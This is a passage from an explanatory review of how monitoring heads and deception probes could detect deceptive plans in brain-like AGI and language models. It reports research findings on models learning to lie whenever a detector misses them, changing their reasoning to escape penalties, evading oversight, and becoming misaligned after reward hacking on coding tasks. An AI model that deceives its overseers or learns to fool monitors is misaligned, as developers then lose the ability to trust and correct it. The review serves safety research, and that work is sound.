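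The protection this gives depends on how often the AGI happens to think of a plan that the head misses. If the head misses one deceptive plan in 1,000, an AGI that considers 5,000 of them will think of about five that the head misses, and the reward will strengthen those five. An AGI that rarely thinks of deceiving anyone would have fewer chances to learn to evade the head.

The human evidence is also mixed. Byrnes says that human social instincts are less reliably kind in practice than in theory. He suggests that many autistic adults learned in childhood to avoid triggering innate social reactions that overwhelm them, for instance by avoiding eye contact. In his view, they can still understand that someone is angry, but without the usual gut reaction. He concedes that this interpretation may be controversial, but if it is right, a belief can stay accurate while its connection to motivation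 weakens, even though the two are learned separately.

Readers of the post asked whether engineers could build the same separation into language models. One suggested gradient routing, which confines particular updates to chosen parts of a network, so that these rewards would change only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter noted that such parameters may not exist, and that creating them might make a model less capable.

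### Detectors in language-model training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. They used language models to create about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app whether anything unusual has happened, and the app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children.

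Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples and then simulated raters who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. The highest-scoring strategy was therefore to lie whenever the detector would miss the lie, and they wanted to know whether a model would learn it.

The result depended partly on the training method. In GRPO, the model wrote several answers to each question and learned which scored best. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models deceived users in more than 85% of their answers, mostly without detection. When it caught 95%, only 8% of answers were deceptive. In DPO, the model learned from fixed pairs of answers, and deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

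A penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model also helped. When Cundy and Gleave used GRPO and a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as they strengthened this penalty. They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor that developers keep out of training.

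Two of those precautions would be difficult to apply to a brain-like AGI. It would learn by trying out its own ideas, which makes it more like the models trained with GRPO. Byrnes also argues in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* that tight limits on how far training can change a brain-like AGI would prevent it from doing almost anything impressive. The detection rate would then matter even more, but designers can measure it only on deception they know about.

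The experiment used one dataset and models of at most eight billion parameters, which their developer had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the results would hold for much larger models. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but a larger model might also learn from fewer missed lies.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results on a less adversarial problem. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. One set of probes found doubtful claims in the answers of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim. A second set of probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores formed part of the reward.

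The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so the reduction didn't come from saying less, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

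The probes were also cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that a larger model with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The probes for detecting doubtful claims were not used in the reward. They still worked on the trained model, although they caught only 56% of its hallucinations when it inserted corrections as it wrote. The reward probes also ranked corrections about equally well when applied to the original model or the trained one. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning to correct mistakes was easier than learning to fool the probes, but they warn that more training might change this.

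*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 forum post, argues that training generally takes the easiest path, so a detector only needs to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. Correcting a false date may be easy to learn, but honesty could be much harder if a lie would complete the AGI's project.

Neither experiment tested the kind of reward Byrnes has in mind. Cundy and Gleave applied their detector to the original model's activity, and Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy. The trained model could affect its reward only through the text it wrote, so both rewards were based on behaviour by Byrnes's definition. A frozen copy protects the detector from changes inside the model, but it would be less useful for a brain-like AGI because it would lack any concepts the AGI had learned since the copy was made.

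A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is closer to a plan that people can inspect. Cundy and Gleave cite an earlier experiment in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating changed their reasoning to avoid the penalties. More recently, OpenAI disclosed that during some of the training of its recent models, it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to graders, the language models that score transcripts for the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the analysis. A small amount of accidental exposure may therefore do little harm, but deliberately penalising bad thoughts would put models under much stronger pressure to change their reasoning.

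### Reserving some heads for checking

Designers could use some heads in training and keep others only for checking. A reserved head would help most if its errors were unrelated to those of the training head. In the example with 1,000 equally risky plans, the training head underestimates the chosen plan by about 3.2 standard deviations. If the two heads' errors are normally distributed, equally large on average, and have a correlation of ρ (rho), the reserved head underestimates the same plan by about

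3.2 × ρ

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0, it has no bias for that plan. With a correlation of 0.8, it is still off by about 2.6 standard deviations, so the designers would receive two reassuring readings for a dangerous plan.

Two heads that share labels and inputs will probably make many of the same errors. Designers could instead train one head on judgements made before the AGI acts, and the other on audits done months later. They could also let the reserved head read a different part of the world-model. Even so, both heads would miss any danger that the world-model doesn't represent.

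It also matters which properties the designers reserve for checking. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guesses that training on internal readings to improve a model's coding style would harm later audits less than training on them to make it safe. Designers could follow this by using task heads in the reward and keeping every deception head for checking. But the AGI would then learn about deception only from rewards based on its behaviour, which Byrnes expects to produce scheming. Splitting the deception heads between training and checking would avoid this, but what the AGI learned from the heads used in training might also weaken those kept for checking.

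Designers would then have to choose whether to freeze the training heads or update them as the AGI changes. The same author thinks updates would probably make the heads more effective as a reward, but would also put more pressure on the AGI to become unreadable by any head of that type. If the heads were frozen, designers could probably still train a new one afterwards. A commenter objected that the post gives no clear argument for treating updates as so much worse. The author presents these views as intuitions and wants experiments to test them.

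The post's author and a commenter also disagree about how the reading should be used in training. Developers can calculate exactly how each connection in the agent affects the reading and adjust the connections accordingly. Or they can use the reading only as a reward, so the agent has to discover by trial and error what lowers it. The author finds the second method less worrying, but the commenter expects it to be worse because the agent might learn habits that defeat many detectors instead of one. The post lists the effect on a detector as an open question.

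Prasad and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which a more resource-intensive check takes over whenever a probe's confidence is low. An AGI's designers could use a head's reading in the reward only when its confidence was high, and ask a person about the rest. This would reduce the damage from doubtful readings, but not from high-confidence mistakes.

### How a silent head can influence the agent

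A head can influence the agent even if its output is kept out of the reward. Unless the designers include a stop-gradient, the head's errors change the world-model it reads. What people do with the head's readings can also affect the agent, and that is harder to control.

Suppose a head's output does not influence the agent, but whenever the head raises an alarm, the developers change the training and start again, until a version of the AGI raises no alarm. If every version is in fact deceptive and the head has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that a version passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The developers would then have selected a deceptive version that the head missed, even though no version received a reward based on the head.

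Companies already make decisions of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before each new stage, and tests during training of how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. It also says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards. Acting on a bad result is better than ignoring it, but developers who retrain after a failed review should use a fresh check on the next version, or at least count the versions they have tried.

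The AGI may also find out about the head. It could read a description of the monitoring system, or notice that reviewers tend to arrive after it has had certain thoughts, and plan accordingly. The head's output would still go only to a log, but the AGI could learn to predict that output from the reviewers' responses.

Designers could add nine random reviews for every one that follows an alarm, so that the AGI would learn little about its latest thought from being reviewed. The random reviews would also provide labels for thoughts that the head had classified as harmless, but the designers would have to carry out ten times as many reviews.

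## Comparison with probes on ordinary neural networks

Nobody can test a monitoring head on a brain-like AGI yet, but researchers have tested many probes on language models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from another network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes input. A silent deception head would do much the same job, so results from deception probes give some idea of how well it would work.

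### How to build a linear probe

Researchers need labelled examples to train a deception probe. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used an easy way to produce them, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. Researchers take simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and give each one to the language model twice, as if the model had written it. An instruction before one copy tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and an instruction before the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The instruction determines the label, so researchers don't have to find cases where the model lied.

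The researchers then record the activations at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word). They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input may cover "The blue whale is the" but not "largest" or "smallest". Because the input doesn't show whether the finished statement is true, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's internal state.

A linear probe calculates

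p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and w · h is the sum of their products. The number b shifts the total up or down. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, if h were (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p = σ(1.5) would be about 0.82. Real models have thousands of activations per token. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones.

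To turn scores into alarms, researchers choose a threshold and test the probe on new data. Suppose the probe gives three deceptive responses scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three deceptive responses (a true-positive rate of 67%) and wrongly flags one of the three honest ones (a false-positive rate of 33%). Lowering the threshold can raise these rates but never reduce them.

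The usual summary of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The six responses form nine such pairs, and the deceptive one scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

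### Deception probes outside their training data

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple facts but tested it on strategic deception, including a model concealing insider trading and a model sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on such datasets, though it sometimes flagged completely honest responses. This was encouraging for anyone hoping to train a monitoring head on simple staged examples.

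Later tests were less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, with 0.984 on the "convincing game" from Liars' Bench, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a set of MASK questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly.

The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance between probes, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the score on the MASK questions from 0.374 to 0.697. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of their specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797. A single probe chosen beforehand averaged 0.721. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception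 worries them and train a probe for it, but this approach wouldn't help with a kind that nobody has thought of.

The activations contained much more information than these probes used. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a similar gap in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm its insider trading, 0.706 when it wrote a report about the trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those tasks scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

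To find the part of the activations that transfers, Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation and searched for the few that worked best on each new task. Probes that used only 8 to 15 of these directions, with weights still learned from role-play, did nearly as well as probes trained on the new task itself. The search needed labelled examples from the new task, but a language model could do part of this search without them, by reading examples that scored very high or very low on each direction and judging which directions expressed a general contrast. Using the 19 directions it rated highest raised the score on the insider-trading report from 0.706 to 0.881, but raised the sandbagging score to only 0.662.

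This is the "finders keepers" problem in a real network. The role-play probe gave heavy weight to features that identified deception in its own training data, even though other features would have worked in more settings. A monitoring head could fail in the same way even if the world-model represents deception well.

Training probes on more varied data helps them handle some changes in the text they classify. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, added responses in different writing styles to the training data and obtained an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles not included in training. These results covered the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. However, a new writing style is a smaller change than a new way of deceiving someone.

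A probe can also fail because two different things are correlated in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Taufeeque and colleagues found that the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 on unfamiliar tasks after reinforcement learning, although that training never used the probe's readings. The paper's own experiments suggest how this can happen. Probes trained only on cases where the model complied scored near zero when the model lied, so they ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000 at the model's last layer, even for a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely.

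If a model always answers truthfully, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, and a probe can learn to read either one. The two differ only when the model lies. An AGI's designers would face the same ambiguity if they trained a head only on honest work, much as they couldn't tell a direct translator from a human simulator using only accurate logs.

Deception learned in training seems harder to detect than deception requested by a prompt. Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. An AGI's deception would probably come from what it had learned, so good results on prompted lies may overstate how well detectors would work on an AGI.

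Larger detectors don't avoid the problem of transfer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to answer whether a response was a lie, using examples from 12 settings. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training, but stayed around 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on false claims about reading pictures made of text characters did transfer to deliberately bad chess, perhaps because both involve a model denying an ability. Asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, whether it had lied gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. The difficulty of labelling deception also arises here. Hopkins and colleagues don't fully trust their labels, about a quarter of which changed when another model checked them.

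### High-stakes conversations and misuse of Gemini

Probes have a stronger record on properties that are easier to label. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, and their training data were invented conversations written by the language model GPT-4o. The paper tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful replies. Their average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, and they used about a millionth of the computation.

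Despite this average, the probes may work poorly as alarms. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, a far higher share than in real use.

The probe also reacted to individual words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its answer when the researchers removed "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" caused it to classify high-stakes messages as low-stakes. Like a head trained by overseers, it could have learned to copy the judgements of its labeller, GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues checked some of those labels by hand and found that people mostly agreed with them.

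Google has put probes into use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that read Gemini's activations while it processes a user's request, to detect attempted cyberattacks. They set the threshold by minimising a weighted average of errors, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. False alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight because real attacks are rare.

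Their results compare a simple linear probe, the improved probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt asking it to classify each request:

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
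| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 20 tokens of a million-token prompt, and each scores 10 while every other token scores −1. The average is about −0.9998, compared with −1 without the attack. The selected probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest, which in this example is 10. An AGI's designers would have to avoid the same mistake, because if software averaged a deception head's readings over a day, ten deceptive thoughts among hundreds of thousands of others would barely change the average.

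Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of classifier, using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large. The probe needs less than a ten-thousandth as much computation as the language model, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. Designers could similarly use heads that need little computation to select which of an AGI's thoughts should get a more computationally intensive check.

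OpenAI's alarm system also starts with probes, so probes are in practical use for AI safety in 2026. But the Gemini probes classify user requests rather than detect deception by the model. Their success is better evidence that monitoring activations at scale takes an acceptable amount of compute than that it can reveal a model's intentions.

### What separates a probe from a monitoring head

Probes and monitoring heads both read a learned network, but researchers normally use them in different ways:

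| | Typical probe | Monitoring head |
|---|---|---|
| When it is trained | After the main network has finished training | While the agent learns, and possibly throughout its use |
| Who supplies the labels | Researchers or another language model | The Steering Subsystem, using sensors, overseers' actions and audits |
| Forecast or classification | Usually classifies the current text or internal state | Can classify the current thought or forecast a later event |
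| Updates during use | Usually none until developers retrain it | Can learn from each new outcome |
| Effect on the network | None, unless developers train the network on its output | Its errors can change the world-model unless there is a stop-gradient |
| Use by the agent | Usually none, though other software may block a response | None if silent; otherwise it can influence valence |

Most of these differences are choices. For a head that classifies the current thought, γ is 0, so later events don't matter. Let its output be p = σ(w · h + b), with h now standing for the latent variables that the head reads. After an example with label c, a standard learning algorithm changes the weights by

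w ← w + α(c − p)h

where α is the learning rate, as before. Researchers can train a linear probe with exactly the same rule. If the head is silent, sits behind a stop-gradient and learns from a fixed set of labels, it is in effect a probe on a brain-like network.

Training a probe on different labels can also make it predict later events. For example, researchers could record a language model's activations at the start of a job and label them by whether the user later complained. The high-stakes probe came fairly close to this, since it classified conversations by whether they could lead to harm, but its labels were based on the text of the conversation rather than on what happened afterward.

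Continued training is a more important difference. McKenzie and colleagues found that training a probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved it significantly. With more examples, the probe outperformed their best prompted language model. A head that learned during use could benefit in the same way, provided the new labels were accurate. It would also need continued training more than a probe does, because a brain-like AGI's world-model would keep changing, whereas developers can fit a probe to one finished version of a language model.

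### Whether explicit thoughts make a system easier to read

Some people expect a brain-like AGI to be easier to monitor than a language model. In Byrnes's account, the Thought Generator has to make a plan active as a thought before the Steering Subsystem can score it, so developers would know where and when to look for a plan. A language model has no separate part that proposes plans for another part to score, and its plan might exist only as activity spread across many layers and tokens. Many language models write out their reasoning, but as Natarajan and colleagues note, the written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

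The separation between world-model and desires might offer another advantage. Engineers could, in principle, run a plan forward inside the world-model without letting the agent act, and check whether the predicted future contained anything terrible.

A plan can be active without being understandable. Byrnes imagines a world-model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers. Running it forward would produce more lists of numbers. Engineers would need to know what the nodes represent, or have a head that had learned to recognise deaths, to find out whether any of those lists meant that people had died.

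In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes calls the comparison with language models a red herring, because the obstacles he lists to interpreting a brain-like AGI would remain even if language models were harder to interpret. Elsewhere he compares the supposed advantage to choosing a 100-kilometre asteroid strike over a 150-kilometre one, since either would kill everyone.

His reply is convincing against anyone who hopes to understand the entire world-model, but less so against monitoring heads, which need labels rather than an explanation of every node. Knowing that every plan passes through one place before the AGI acts on it would help with monitoring, although it would not solve the problems of a changing world-model or new kinds of deception.

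A discovery in July 2026 also made language models look less different. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude models using a question from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a person who can describe a deliberate plan about where to go shopping but doesn't notice the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

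Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for internal activity that disposes a model to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

The fraction measures how a small change in activity at layer ℓ would alter activity at the final layer, for the current token and later ones. E is the average over many tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the current activity by J and then applying the model's normal method for choosing words gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to produce. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts, even if it never mentions them in this one.

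In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. It copied the sentence, but "orange" topped the lens's list. In another, they asked it to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the activity for "Soccer" with that for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby", so the activity was affecting the answer.

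Only about 25 words are meaningfully active in this workspace at a time. They never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but they strongly influence what the model reports. The workspace part of a concept's internal pattern holds only 6–7% of the pattern's variation. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the pattern was swapped. Without the workspace, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

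Like Byrnes's dictionary heads, the lens gives one reading per word, but it needs no labelled examples. It also picked up signs of bad intentions in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. When these models were given an ordinary request to write a program that checks credit-card numbers, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" dominated the readings as the response began. A normally trained model gave essentially no such readings across 40 coding requests, which suggests that "fraud" did not appear merely because the task involved credit cards. The signal did not appear on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tried only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

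The lens can also miss information that a model is using. When the researchers asked Claude for the next word of a passage set in the past, its answer fitted the tense, but "past" did not appear in the readings. The word appeared only when they asked when the events took place. If a model deceived people through a similar automatic skill, its workspace might contain nothing about deception. The lens is limited to single-token concepts, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Like the dictionary heads, the lens doesn't show who is deceiving whom, because it produces separate words.

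Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that language models have the brain's architecture. The brain's workspace is thought to rely on loops that return signals to earlier regions. In a language model, information spreads through the layers in a single pass, and it isn't clear that concepts compete for entry as sharply as they do in the brain.

This finding weakens the argument that only brain-like systems have something resembling an explicit thought. Byrnes's design may still have an advantage, because every plan in it has to be scored as a thought, while a language model's plans don't have to pass through the workspace. But that advantage is theoretical, and people can already inspect a language model's workspace.

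### Assessor heads on a transformer

Engineers could also try to give a language model some of the brain-like structure. The forum post *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* proposes adding several Thought Assessors to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer would act as the Thought Generator, and each thought would be roughly one sentence. Extra output heads would score each sentence for properties such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

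At each step, the model would write several candidate sentences. A function written by people would combine each sentence's scores into one valence. The system would add the best sentence to its context if its valence was positive, and carry out an action the sentence described, such as sending a message, only if its valence was very positive.

The author wants to train the heads from very early in the model's development, alongside its training on internet text, and argues that later fine-tuning can't reliably confine a model to one pattern of behaviour. The training would begin with simple concepts because the model understands little at first. Other AI systems would supply the labels, which the author expects to generalise better than the low-level signals a brainstem can provide.

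The heads in the transformer version would be less like Byrnes's Thought Assessors than they first appear. The Thought Assessors learn from what happens to the agent, so a bad forecast can be corrected later. In the transformer version, the Steering Subsystem only combines the heads' scores. It has no senses and sends no corrections during use. The heads would therefore act more like several probes trained early, and any mistake in the AI-generated labels could persist.

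The system would also use the heads' predictions to choose between sentences, so it would tend to favour sentences whose honesty the heads overestimated. Having each head predict one narrow property is meant to limit this, but those predictions can still be wrong.

The post reports no experiment. Its author planned to start by building a generator of synthetic training data, and thought that training the heads throughout the model's development was the part furthest from current research. Prasad and colleagues ran a related experiment on hallucination, in which probes scored a model's corrections, but they trained the probes on a finished model and for a single property. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a transformer, one with honesty heads from the start and one with probes fitted afterwards, using the same labels. Researchers could then compare them on kinds of deception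 absent from those labels, where existing probes have done worst.
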